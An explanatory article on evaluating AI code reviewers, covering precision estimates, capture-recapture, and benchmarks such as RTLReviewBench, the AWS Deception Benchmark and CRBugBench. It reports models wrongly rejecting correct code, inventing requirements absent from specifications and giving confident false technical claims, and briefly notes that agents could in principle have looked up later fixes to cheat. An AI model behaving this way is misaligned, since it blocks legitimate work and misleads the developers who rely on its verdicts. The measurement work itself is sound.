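Without extra context, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone wrote more than three times as many comments as the engineers had checked for all six models together. About 6,800 of its comments matched nothing in the key and were counted as wrong, but unless they were largely repeats, nobody can have looked at most of them. If one in ten of them named a real flaw, Claude's true precision would be about 18%, roughly twice the reported 8.7%, so the reported figure is better read as a lower limit. The human checks make the entries in the key more trustworthy, but they can't show that a comment outside the key is wrong.

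The agents' recall was low for the simpler reason that they wrote few comments. As an agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote fewer than two per pull request, while the key averages 7.5 entries. Even if all 380 of its comments had been correct and none had repeated another, its recall could not have passed 25%. Its precision was far higher than that of the other four models in Claude Code, which ranged from 9.9% to 15.3%. Its contributions to the key through Claude Code don't explain that lead, because the other four models contributed in the same way.

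### Checking a sample of the findings

Builders can estimate precision by adjudicating a random sample of the unmatched comments, meaning that people decide which ones name real flaws. Suppose a reviewer makes 1,000 comments and 200 match the key. If people check a random 100 of the other 800 and find 25 valid, then about 200 of the 800 are probably valid. The estimated precision is then 40%, compared with 20% if only matches count.

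Adjudication also works when there is no answer key. *Agentic Property-Based Testing* (Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues, 2025) had an agent look for bugs in 100 Python packages, many of them widely used. In property-based testing, a programmer states a rule that should hold for all valid inputs, and a tool generates inputs that might break it. For example, if a function splits a dictionary (a table of names and values) into chunks, recombining the chunks should give the original dictionary. The agent worked out such rules from the code and its documentation, wrote and ran the tests, and considered whether each failure was a real bug. In a toolkit for Amazon's cloud service, it found a function that broke the dictionary rule by returning the first chunk repeatedly.

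The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, wrote 984 bug reports. Maaz and colleagues had the model score them all, then drew 50 at random from the top 80%. Two of the researchers judged each of the 50 separately and discussed their disagreements. They decided that 56% of the 50 described valid bugs and 32% described valid bugs worth reporting to the package's maintainers.

With only 50 reports, these figures are imprecise. The usual 95% confidence interval for a share p in a sample of n is:

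p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For p = 0.56 and n = 50, this gives an interval of 42% to 70%. Halving its width would take four times as many reports.

The formula accounts only for random sampling error. The sample also excluded the 20% of reports that the model rated least convincing, so the share of valid bugs among all 984 is probably below 56%. If none of the excluded reports were valid, it would be about 45%. Each report cost $5.56, which Maaz and colleagues convert to $9.93 per valid bug by applying the 56% to every report. At 45%, each valid bug would cost about $12.40.

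The two researchers' first judgements also agreed poorly, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.31. The students who checked SWR-Bench reached 0.66, but they had the reviewers' discussions to help them. One difficulty is that a program can break a reasonable rule on purpose. For example, the agent reported that `LookupDict` in the package requests doesn't behave like a dictionary, despite its name. A user had raised the same point in 2022, and the maintainer had replied that it wasn't meant to behave like one.

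Maaz and colleagues picked five particularly interesting bugs to report to the maintainers. Three of the reports led to merged fixes, and a fourth fix was still awaiting a decision. The fifth report was about a function that calculates the date of Easter but sometimes returned a day other than Sunday. The maintainers replied that this was intended, because of differences between calendars, but agreed that it was confusing. Even hand-picked findings can therefore turn out not to be bugs when someone who knows the code checks them.

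In a second, stricter phase of the project, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues paid three experts to review the most severe bugs, which took an average of one hour per bug (*Finding bugs across the Python ecosystem with Claude and property-based testing*). The researchers dropped any bug that even one expert was unsure about, then checked the rest themselves before reporting them. This is considerate to maintainers, but it would be a poor way to score precision, because a real bug would count as a false alarm whenever one expert had doubts.

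At an hour each, checking all 984 reports would take about six months of full-time work. Other projects have checked findings faster. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) mentions a study by the security company Forescout that confirmed 99 of 312 possible vulnerabilities in networking software. Validation took about 80 hours, or roughly 15 minutes per candidate, after about 10 hours of automatic analysis.

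Counting how many reviewers raise a finding is an easier way to judge whether it is valid. The cheapest tier of GitHub's Copilot code review runs four AI reviewers and publishes a comment only if enough of them raise the same issue. This filter would work badly for building an answer key because it would discard flaws that only one reviewer notices, which are the kind most likely to be missing from the key already.

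### Estimating the flaws that nobody found

Checking reports gives an estimate of precision but not recall, because the reports don't include the bugs the agent missed. A method called capture-recapture can estimate the number of missed bugs. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch some more. If 60% of the second catch has marks, the first catch probably contained about 60% of the fish in the lake.

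Software researchers have applied the same idea to code inspections, with two inspectors in place of the two catches. Suppose that one reviewer finds 12 flaws and another finds 10, and that six of these are the same. The first reviewer found six of the second's ten flaws, or 60%. If 12 flaws are also 60% of the total, the total is 20:

- estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20
- flaws seen = 12 + 10 − 6 = 16
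- estimated flaws that nobody found = 20 − 16 = 4

To see why this works, let N be the true number of flaws, and suppose the two reviewers find each flaw with probabilities p and q. On average, the first finds pN flaws and the second finds qN. If one reviewer finding a flaw doesn't change the other's chance of finding it, both will find pqN of the same flaws on average. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives N.

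By the same reasoning, an incomplete key is good enough for measuring recall as long as the flaws it omits are no harder for the reviewer to find than the flaws it includes. The second reviewer's ten flaws, used as a key, omit half of the estimated 20, but the first reviewer's recall on them is 0.60, the same as 12 out of 20. Measured precision is still too low, because every real flaw the reviewer finds outside the key counts as a mistake.

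But flaws differ in difficulty, which usually makes the estimate too low. Suppose a change has ten easy flaws, each of which either reviewer finds 90% of the time, and ten hard ones, which either finds 10% of the time. On average, each reviewer finds nine easy flaws and one hard one. They share 8.1 of the easy flaws (10 × 0.9 × 0.9) and 0.1 of the hard ones (10 × 0.1 × 0.1), for a total of 8.2. The estimated number of flaws is 10 × 10 / 8.2, or about 12, when the true number is 20. Together the reviewers have found almost 12, so the review looks nearly complete while about eight flaws remain. The overlap is large because both reviewers found most of the easy flaws, even though they both missed most of the hard ones.

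Mistakes in the counts can instead make the estimate too high. Suppose three of the first reviewer's 12 findings and three of the second's ten are false, and none of the false findings are shared. The reviewers then found nine and seven real flaws, with six in common. The estimate should be 10.5, not 20, so people need to remove false findings before doing the calculation. Failing to notice that two comments describe the same flaw also raises the estimate, because it makes the overlap look smaller. If the original counts had included five shared flaws instead of six, the estimate would have been 24.

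Shared blind spots are a particular worry with AI reviewers, because models learn from much of the same material. In GitHub's tests, with a budget of $3 per review, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 together caught 66.2% of the critical bugs in ReviewBench, while the best single-model set-up caught 61.3%, Help Net Security reports. If two reviewers each caught 61.3% and their misses were unrelated, they would together catch about 85%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the two models shared a budget that the single model had to itself. Still, a gain this small would be expected if the models miss many of the same bugs.

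The estimate leaves out flaws that no reviewer in the group can find. Reviewers who see only the diff of the reminder program can't discover that the email still says "ends today", no matter how many reviewers there are, because that text is in a file they can't open.

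## How often do models call correct code flawed?

A model that calls everything flawed has perfect recall on a benchmark that contains only flawed items and asks only for a verdict. Exposing this strategy requires correct items. A benchmark that includes them can report both a false acceptance rate, which is the share of flawed items that the model calls correct, and a false rejection rate, which is the share of correct items that it calls flawed. A model that calls everything flawed has a false acceptance rate of 0% and a false rejection rate of 100%.

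### Two versions of the same item

Correct items are a fair test only if they resemble the flawed ones. SWR-Bench's clean pull requests are about as large as its flawed ones, but they are still different changes to different code. A matched pair removes most of the remaining differences, because the reviewer separately sees a flawed and a correct version of the same item. For the program that should send each customer one reminder when seven days or fewer remain, a pair might be:

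```
flawed     if 0 <= c.days_left < 7 and not c.reminded:
correct    if 0 <= c.days_left <= 7 and not c.reminded:
```

A reviewer who distrusts every comparison of dates will call both versions flawed and be right about one of them. Its accuracy is therefore 50%, the same as guessing by coin toss. Pair accuracy is stricter because it counts only the pairs in which the reviewer judges both versions correctly. This reviewer would score 0% on it, below the 25% expected from coin tosses.

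### Hardware modules that models wrongly rejected

RTLReviewBench, Mahmud's November 2026 benchmark of hardware review, has 114 pairs, each with a correct and a flawed version of the same module (a small unit of a circuit design). In 97 pairs, the flawed version is a failed attempt by a code-writing model. In the other 17, engineers inserted the flaw by hand. Mahmud simulated all the modules and kept a pair only if the correct version passed its tests and the flawed one failed them.

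The 12 models had no tools and answered "correct" or "buggy" for each module, or abstained. (The 12 include Claude Haiku 5.5 twice, with and without extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers.)

| Model | Bugs missed (of 114) | Correct modules rejected (of 114) | Pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, thinking | 3 | 2 | 94.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 4 | 2 | 94.7% |
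| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 6 | 93.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 13 | 87.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0 | 15 | 86.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 | 17 | 84.2% |
| o4-mini | 3 | 18 | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4 | 33 | 69.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 4 | 44 | 57.9% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3 | 61 | 45.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 67 | 40.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 30 | 47 | 36.0% |

Together, the models rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Without Llama, which missed 30 bugs, the totals are 278 false rejections and 29 missed bugs. If the benchmark had contained only the flawed modules, GPT-4.1 would have looked slightly better than Claude Haiku 5.5, because it missed two bugs and Claude Haiku 5.5 missed four. But GPT-4.1 called both versions buggy in 66 of the 114 pairs.

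The pooled totals are a poor guide to any one model. Several of the models that reject the most are old (GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025), and the best models make few errors of either kind. The modules are also small (at most 134 lines), and most come from a public test set that the models may have seen in training.

Mahmud read the rejections and found three common causes. Models misapplied the rules of Verilog, invented requirements that weren't in the specification, or objected to legal ways of writing the code. For example, one correct module shifts a four-bit number to the left and stores the result in eight bits. Verilog does this calculation at the width of the destination, so nothing gets lost, but Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected the module with 98% confidence on the grounds that the shift would cut off everything beyond four bits.

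Such errors would be hard to filter out by the model's stated confidence. Gemma 4 reported full confidence in 224 of its 228 verdicts, although 48 of the 228 were wrong. Mahmud also had three models judge every module five times and took each model's majority verdict, but accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 percentage points. A model gave the same answer all five times on 93% to 94% of the modules, so voting couldn't correct most of its errors. With a vote among three different models, the best trio got 98.2% of the modules right, compared with 97.4% for the best single model, but Mahmud picked that trio after seeing the results. The advantage disappeared when the trio was chosen on one part of the data and tested on another.

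### Mistakes in the labels

The benchmark originally had 120 pairs. After the models answered, Mahmud examined modules that had narrowly failed their tests and found that six labelled "buggy" had correct logic. Three failed because explicit time delays made their output arrive too late for the test clock, and the other three failed because of how the simulator treats the first instant of a run.

The models had mostly called these six modules correct, and the benchmark had counted those answers as missed bugs. The six pairs produced 59 apparent misses, as many as the other 114 pairs combined. They also made most models seem to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one code generator, but all of those misses came from the three modules with delays. Removing the six pairs raised the ratio of false rejections to misses from 2.8 to 5.5. Models made more false rejections than misses either way, but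 about half of the 5.5 ratio depends on an audit of six labels.

At least one flawed module is still labeled correct, and all 12 models were marked wrong for rejecting it. Its specification includes a grid of required outputs. For one combination of inputs the grid requires a 1, but the module produces a 0, and its tests don't catch the error. So 12 of the 325 rejections counted as false were right. The wrong label barely affects GPT-4.1's total, but it accounts for half of Claude Haiku 5.5's.

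Mahmud also used the pairs to compare real bugs with mutants. For each of 42 designs, the benchmark had a correct module, a faulty version written by a model and a mutant with one automatic change. In 504 checks of each kind, the 12 models missed the real bug 28 times (5.6%) and the mutant 9 times (1.8%). This comparison is much cleaner than the one by Kumar and colleagues, and the mutants were again easier to spot. Mahmud attributes the difference to mutants changing one visible symbol, while a model's own bug sits in code that was meant to look right. The mutants add no data on false rejection, because the correct modules are the same in both sets.

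### Explaining before and after the verdict

A language model writes its answer from left to right. If the answer format puts the verdict first, a model without hidden reasoning commits itself before it has worked anything out. Mahmud tested this on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4, by changing the order of verdict and reason and, separately, by telling the models to trace the circuit step by step. The table shows their average accuracy:

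| | Verdict first | Reason first |
|---|---|---|
| Short reason | 73.5% | 81.4% |
| Step-by-step trace | 72.2% | 86.7% |

Tracing the circuit helped only when it came before the verdict. With both changes, GPT-4.1's false rejections fell from 67 to 22, but its missed bugs rose from 2 to 10. GPT-4.1 mini's false rejections fell from 61 to 21, and its missed bugs rose from 3 to 16. Only Gemma improved without missing more bugs, with false rejections down from 44 to 18 and misses unchanged at 4. The new format therefore partly made two of the three models more lenient. Models that already reasoned at length changed little.

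An earlier experiment on ordinary software seems to contradict this, because asking for explanations made false rejection worse. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, took more than 700 short Python tasks from three public test sets, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. For each task they had a correct and a buggy solution, and they asked five models whether the code met the requirement. One prompt asked only for yes or no. A second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and corrected code if the answer was no. These are the false rejection rates on the two larger sets:

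| Model | HumanEval: verdict only | with explanation | with explanation and fix | MBPP: verdict only | with explanation | with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% |
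| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% |

All five models rejected more correct code with the third prompt than with the first. Adding only a request for an explanation greatly increased these rejections for GPT-4o and Llama but reduced them for Mistral. When GPT-4o gave only a verdict on the MBPP programs, it accepted 19 buggy ones and rejected 184 correct ones. With the third prompt, it accepted almost no buggy ones but rejected 451 correct ones, an increase of 267.

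The order of the answers helps reconcile the two experiments. Jin and Chen's prompts asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation couldn't inform it, and Mahmud also found no benefit from explanations that came after the verdict. The order doesn't account for the extra rejections, though. Jin and Chen think that asking for explanations and fixes pushes models towards finding fault. The wording of the third prompt may add to this, because two of its three steps apply only if the answer is no.

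Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 false rejections by their main complaint. Almost half (48.2%) cited a supposed error in the program's logic, often without an input that would show it. Another 14.1% relied on a requirement that the model had added, 13.2% on a boundary error that didn't exist, and 11.7% on a misreading of the task. Complaints about style were rare. Some of the rejections may be fair, because a short task description can allow several behaviours and the reference solution implements only one of them. The models tested are also well behind current ones, so the rates are out of date.

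Jin and Chen built a filter to check models' claims that code is flawed. It runs the original code and the model's corrected version on the same tests. If the original passes, and the corrected version either fails or passes and behaves the same way, the filter changes the verdict to "correct". This cut the average false rejection rate from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, while false acceptance rose only slightly in most cases.

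However, the filter's tests include the benchmark's own, which the correct solutions are known to pass. A team with tests that good could run them on the code directly and would have little need for the model's verdict. Without them, the filter would have only the tests GPT-4o generates from the task description, and Jin and Chen's averages don't show how well it works with those alone.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

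A model that rejects most code will correctly reject some buggy code without finding the bug. In Mahmud's audit of explanations, models correctly called code buggy in 1,309 verdicts. Judges labelled 50 of these as based on a false technical claim, and a person confirmed 48 of the 50. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which reject over half of all correct modules, account for 17 of the 50, and Llama accounts for another 12.

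One of these modules resets without waiting for the clock, which violates the specification. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 got credit for calling it buggy, but both objected only to a legal way of declaring an output and didn't mention the reset. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly accepted the declaration but also overlooked the reset error, which was its only missed bug in the benchmark.

The judges GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each rated explanations by models from their own company more favourably, in Claude's case by up to 9 percentage points. The tie-breaking judge came from a third company.

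Jin and Chen's figures on bug types probably understate how often models' explanations are useful. When a model correctly rejected buggy code, its explanation described the right symptom in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and test set, but the right type of bug in only 38% to 75%. The types overlap, so a useful explanation can be marked wrong. In one of the paper's examples, a function should count the digits of a number by removing them one at a time until the number reaches 0, but its loop stops at 12. The model identified the faulty condition and explained that the loop should continue to 0, which is enough for a programmer to fix the bug. The benchmark counted this as a wrong diagnosis because the model described the problem as missing logic, while the answer key lists it as a wrong value.

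### Safe code that looks dangerous

False rejection is a particular problem in security, where the same risky-looking line can be harmless or disastrous depending on what surrounds it. AWS's *The state of AI for security* describes the Deception Benchmark, which Amazon's cloud-computing business released in September 2026 to test whether models can tell the difference. It has 9,695 scored samples in two groups, and about half of the samples are safe:

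- In 6,988 samples, the vulnerable and safe versions differ by a small fix in the code. For example, a web page may put a visitor's input into a database query, which can let an attacker rewrite the query. The safe version passes the input separately, so the database never treats it as a command.
- In the other 2,707, the code is the same and the protection lies outside it. A program might be open to an attack that makes it send requests to internal servers, but a network rule supplied with the sample blocks those requests.

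AWS publishes the samples without their labels and mixes in 5,127 unscored samples, so that developers can't easily tune a model to the test. Outsiders therefore can't check the labels. AWS had several reviewers examine each label independently, and if they couldn't agree, it removed the sample from scoring rather than correcting the label. A human check of 100 random scored samples found no wrong labels. This is reassuring, but a check of that size would still have about a 5% chance of finding none if 3% of the labels were wrong.

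AWS tested 12 models in a single pass without tools, first with a direct question and then with a prompt that asked for proof that an attacker could exploit the flaw. The table shows six of them:

| Model | Safe code flagged, direct | Vulnerabilities missed, direct | Safe code flagged, with proof | Vulnerabilities missed, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.5% | 5.2% | 24.9% | 16.8% |
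| GPT-5.4 | 81.0% | 1.5% | 10.1% | 33.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.2% | 1.1% | 10.2% | 44.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91.3% | 0.1% | 42.7% | 7.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.5% | 0.9% | 58.6% | 23.1% |
| Mistral Large | 99.0% | 0.0% | 49.3% | 20.6% |

When asked directly whether code was vulnerable, most models said yes for nearly every sample. Asking for proof reduced false alarms for all 12 models but made them all miss more vulnerabilities. No model kept both its false-alarm and miss rates below 10%, which AWS considers the minimum standard for production use. Models with similar accuracy can also make very different errors. Claude Opus 5 with the direct question and GPT-5.4 with the request for proof both get about 77% of the samples right, but Claude's errors are mostly false alarms and GPT-5.4's are mostly missed vulnerabilities.

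AWS made its samples deliberately hard, so these error rates don't measure how often models are wrong about everyday code. It generated samples, tried them on leading models, made them harder and tried again. Help Net Security's *AWS puts AI vulnerability detection to the test* confirms that AWS excluded samples that models could easily classify. If a model wrongly flags 50 of 1,000 safe samples, its error rate is 5%. If the builders keep those 50 and only 50 of the other 950, the same model's error rate on the benchmark is 50%.

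Selection can distort the ranking too. A model that helped to choose the samples will do worse on them than an equally good model that didn't, because the samples are hard for that model in particular. In its announcement, AWS doesn't name the models it used to choose the samples, so GPT-5.6 Sol's poor showing against the older GPT-5.4 is hard to interpret. The benchmark does give good evidence that current models reliably fail on some safe code in a single pass. AWS didn't test complete security products, which can use tools and check a finding in several steps.

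### How often a flag is right

Even an error rate measured on ordinary code doesn't tell a team how far to trust a flag, meaning a verdict of "flawed". That also depends on the base rate, the share of items that really are flawed. If f is the base rate, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate, then:

share of flags that are right = f × (1 − a) / (f × (1 − a) + (1 − f) × r)

Take a reviewer who misses 3% of flaws and rejects 15% of correct items, roughly as o4-mini did in RTLReviewBench. Out of 1,000 items, it will flag:

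| Flawed items | Flawed items flagged | Correct items flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 485 | 75 | 87% |
| 100 | 97 | 135 | 42% |
| 10 | about 10 | about 149 | 6% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in all three rows, but when flaws are rare, there are many more correct items it can wrongly flag. A benchmark of matched pairs is always in the top row because half of its items are flawed, so precision measured on one will usually be higher than the precision a team sees in its own work.

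The calculation is simpler with odds. A flag multiplies the odds that an item is flawed by (1 − a) / r, which here is 0.97 / 0.15, or about 6.5. If a tenth of the items are flawed, a flag raises the odds from 1:9 to about 6.5:9, a probability of 42%. When GPT-5.6 Sol is asked the direct question on the Deception Benchmark, the factor is 0.991 / 0.925, or 1.07, so a flag on such samples carries almost no information.

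In this example, the reviewer's approvals are far more reliable than its flags. Of 1,000 items, 100 of which are flawed, it approves 768, and only three of those are flawed. More than half of its flags are wrong, but a team could still sensibly use it to decide which changes need less human attention.

If one item in a hundred is flawed, a reviewer's false rejection rate has to fall to about 1% before half of its flags are right. Claude Haiku 5.5 comes close in RTLReviewBench, where its rate is 1.8%, and 36% of its flags would be right at that base rate. But it wrongly rejected only two of 114 correct modules, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 6%. The share of its flags that are right would be roughly 80% at the low end of that interval and 14% at the high end. A benchmark needs thousands of correct items to show whether a reviewer is good enough for code that is mostly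 right.

The base rate of flaws will be high in a model's untested first draft and low in mature software that many people have already examined, such as the file-transfer tool curl. SC Media's *AI security’s cost bottleneck isn’t tokens* reports that a scan of curl's 176,000 lines with Anthropic's Claude Mythos produced five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After a few hours of analysis, curl's developers concluded that one of the five was real and of low severity.

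## How many bugs do current systems find in real code changes?

Two benchmarks from late 2026 measure how many known bugs AI systems find in changes that are about to be merged, which is when teams mostly want a review. In CRBugBench, the best agent finds 71.9%. In CR-Bench-v2, released a month later, the best systems find about a third. Every item in both benchmarks contains a bug, so neither measures how often a system would reject correct code.

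### Known bugs in 1,800 pull requests

Yang and colleagues built CRBugBench from 98 public GitHub projects (1,000 tasks) and two very large private codebases at one company (800 tasks). In half of the public tasks, a human reviewer pointed out the bug and the author fixed it before the merge. In the other half, reviewers missed the bug, and somebody reported and fixed it later. The team used SZZ to trace these later fixes back to the changes that introduced the bugs, then had a language model check the results. The model rejected 432 of 1,168, which suggests how many wrong entries SZZ alone would have put in the answer key. The team also inspected 40 finished tasks and found that 37 contained a real bug that a reviewer could have found with the material provided.

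The agent receives the project's code, the change, and the pull request's title and description, but isn't told that there is a bug. It lists its findings, most severe first, and gets credit under recall@5 if one of the first five describes the known bug. The table shows results for six of the ten models, all running in GitHub's Copilot command-line agent with its standard review prompt. The last three columns are averages over both kinds of bug.

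| Model | Caught before merge, recall@5 | Caught after merge, recall@5 | Recall@1 | Findings per review | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 42% | 6.3 | $2.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 39% | 2.8 | $1.76 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 37% | 3.1 | $1.77 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% | 37% | 3.1 | $0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 36% | 2.3 | $1.22 |
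| GPT-5-mini | 54.7% | 33.4% | 30% | 3.1 | $0.13 |

Averaged over the two kinds of bug, Claude Opus 5 finds 71.9% of the bugs and Claude Opus 4.6, which is about five months older, finds 47.7%. Most of that gain comes from later findings, since the gap shrinks from 24 percentage points to six if only the first finding counts. Opus 4.6 usually stops after two findings, while Opus 5 writes about six.

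An author who reads all of Opus 5's findings will learn about more bugs, but CRBugBench doesn't measure precision, so it can't show whether reading the four extra findings is worth the time.

### Which bugs the agents miss

Yang and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each feature of the change and the bug relates to the odds of detection, holding the others constant. Odds are the chance of detection divided by the chance of a miss, so a 50% chance means odds of 1. An odds ratio of 2 doubles the odds, which raises a 50% chance to 67%.

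| Feature | Odds ratio | What a 50% chance of detection becomes |
|---|---|---|
| The bug is visible in the diff | 2.62 | 72% |
| The bug is of high or critical severity | 1.91 | 66% |
| The change is more mixed (code, tests and settings together, say) | 0.80 | 44% |
| The diff is one standard deviation larger (on a logarithmic scale) | 0.59 | 37% |
| The pull request is itself a bug fix, compared with a new feature | 0.52 | 34% |

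These are only associations, and a language model assigned the severity and visibility labels. Most of the associations are expected, but the last row is more surprising. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent reviewing a bug fix concentrates on whether the fix works and pays less attention to what else it might break.

On the private codebases, performance fell by up to 25.5%, which probably means percentage points, since the paper uses "%" that way elsewhere. Only 22.8% of the bugs there are visible in the diff, compared with 46.1% in the public projects. This difference accounts for about a fifth of the drop. Yang and colleagues think that private code also requires more specialised knowledge. Some of the public bugs may also have been in the models' training data, which would make the public scores too high. The comparison can't separate these explanations, but a company with a large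 private codebase should probably expect less than 72%.

Agents seldom miss a bug because they failed to open the right file. Across the six leading models, agents opened the file with the bug in 95.6% of runs, but many then commented on that file without identifying the bug. Claude Opus 5 commented on the right file in 91.9% of runs and diagnosed the bug in 75%.

The agents also rarely test their suspicions. Reading and searching made up 75% of their steps, and running code only 8%. Opus 5 ran code somewhat more often than GPT-5.6 Sol (9.7% of steps against 6.9%) and kept working for longer. Half of its runs lasted more than 35 steps, compared with 17 for Sol. In a few cases the extra work clearly helped. While reviewing a change to the video downloader yt-dlp, Opus 5 fetched about 25 archived web pages, ran the new code, and found that the code could extract video IDs from only two of the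 nine livestream pages tested.

(That example also shows that the agents had some access to the internet, although the researchers had restricted it. An agent could in principle have looked up the later fix. An AI-assisted audit of the runs found no cheating.)

Models missed other bugs because they relied on what the code's author had written about it. In a change to the browser-testing tool Selenium, the description and a code comment both misstated what a condition did, and every model approved it. A reader who trusts the description of the subscription-reminder change could make the same mistake, because the description says "when seven days or fewer remain" but the code says "less than seven".

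### More effort, better prompts and more agents

Copilot's standard prompt encourages models to report only important findings. Yang and colleagues tried another that asks for a comprehensive list, still ranked by severity. Claude Opus 4.8's recall@5 rose by 5.8 percentage points and its cost rose by 10%. GPT-5.6 Sol's recall@5 rose by 5.3 points and its cost fell slightly. At least part of the gain came from simply reporting more findings, because recall@5 counts up to five per review and both models had been reporting about three. Opus 5 was already reporting enough to fill all five places, and its recall@5 didn't improve.

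Adding agents produced a similar gain but was more expensive. When an orchestrating agent combined five independent reviews by GPT-5.6 Sol, recall@5 rose by 4.7 points at 5.5 times the cost. Combining three reviews by different models did no better than combining three by Sol alone (59.8% versus 60.8%), which fits the earlier evidence that leading models miss many of the same bugs. Letting one agent delegate parts of the review to others raised recall by 6.0 points on bugs caught after the code was merged, but lowered it by 3.7 points on bugs caught before.

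More reasoning helps too. GPT-5.6 Luna went from about 36% at its lowest setting to 57% at its highest, but the cost rose 23-fold.

### What the comparison with people means

Yang and colleagues report that human reviewers caught 50% of the bugs, the best agent caught 71.9%, and the two together caught 82.1%. The human figure follows from how the tasks were chosen, since the public benchmark has 500 bugs that reviewers caught and 500 that they missed. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the agent is a better reviewer than a person.

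Suppose the builders had instead used 800 bugs that reviewers caught and 200 that they missed, and that Opus 5 found the same share of each kind as before:

- human reviewers = 80%
- Opus 5 = 0.8 × 79.6% + 0.2 × 64.2% = 76.5%
- together = 80% + 0.2 × 64.2% = 92.8%

The reviewers would now score higher than Opus 5, although neither's ability has changed. Yang and colleagues collected roughly equal numbers of both kinds of bug, but they sampled a fixed number of review threads and bug fixes from each project. The balance therefore doesn't show what share of bugs reviewers catch in practice. Their sample also leaves out bugs that nobody has noticed.

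The 64.2% figure is more informative. Opus 5 would have named nearly two thirds of the bugs that got past human review and that somebody later had to fix, all within its first five findings. That is good evidence that an agent adds something to human review, but little evidence about whether an agent could replace it.

The regression also suggests that people are relatively better at finding maintainability problems, and agents at finding severe bugs and reliability problems. Part of this difference may again come from how the bugs were selected. A reviewer may object to code that will be hard to maintain, but users are unlikely to file a bug report about it, so such problems will mostly be among the bugs that people caught.

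### CR-Bench-v2 and the commercial tool

Pereira and colleagues started with the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench. They kept a task if a language model judged that careful review might have prevented the bug, and if the lines changed by the fix traced back to exactly one pull request. This left 174 tasks from 11 Python projects, including 63 from Django, a web framework.

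The evaluation covered four models in two set-ups. In the first, the model reviews the diff in a single pass. In the second, called Reflexion, the model reviews the diff, then rereads it for bugs it missed and revises its review. The evaluation also included Gemini Code Assist, a commercial review tool from Google. The figures are averages over the three judges described earlier.

| System | Known bugs detected | Comments rated useful |
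|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Reflexion | 33.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2, Reflexion | 33.0% | 89.8% |
| GPT-5.2, single pass | 28.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, single pass | 23.4% | 69.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B, Reflexion | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, Reflexion | 13.4% | 61.2% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | 78.0% |

Rereading the diff improved detection for every model. With Reflexion, the two GPT-5 models found 46% and 49% of the high-severity bugs but only about a quarter of the medium-severity ones.

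Judges called 78% of Gemini Code Assist's comments useful, a higher share than for GPT-5-mini, but the tool found only about 14 of the 174 known bugs. A developer who tried it for a week might well be satisfied, because they wouldn't see the bugs it missed. The uncertainty around its usefulness rate is about twice as large as for GPT-5-mini, so it probably wrote far fewer comments than the other systems, which may explain some of the misses. The 78% is also uncertain because it averages judgements of 58%, 78% and 98%.

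### How 72% and 33% can both be right

One model, GPT-5-mini, appears in both benchmarks, which makes it possible to compare them more directly. All of CR-Bench-v2's bugs were reported after the merge, so the fair comparison is with that half of CRBugBench:

| Benchmark and system | Bugs included | Known bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| CRBugBench, Claude Opus 5 | all | 71.9% |
| CRBugBench, Claude Opus 5 | caught after merge | 64.2% |
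| CRBugBench, GPT-5-mini | caught after merge | 33.4% |
| CR-Bench-v2, GPT-5-mini, Reflexion | caught after merge | 33.7% |
| CR-Bench-v2, GPT-5-mini, single pass | caught after merge | 23.4% |

The two benchmarks give almost the same score for the same model and the same kind of bug. About 31 points of the difference between their headline scores come from using different models, and about eight come from including bugs that reviewers had caught. CR-Bench-v2 didn't test any model as strong as Opus 5.

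Each of these figures comes from one of the two papers, but neither paper compares them. The close match is partly luck, because the benchmarks differ in several other ways that must roughly cancel out.

Access to the code should raise scores on CRBugBench relative to CR-Bench-v2, because CRBugBench's agents could search the whole project and run it. Pereira and colleagues describe the CR-Bench-v2 tasks as having full repository context, but in both of their set-ups the model sees only the title, description and diff, and has no tools. More than half of the public bugs in CRBugBench aren't visible in the diff. If the same is true of CR-Bench-v2, its models had to guess at many of them. Neither paper tests the same model with and without access to the project, so we don't know how much access affects the scores.

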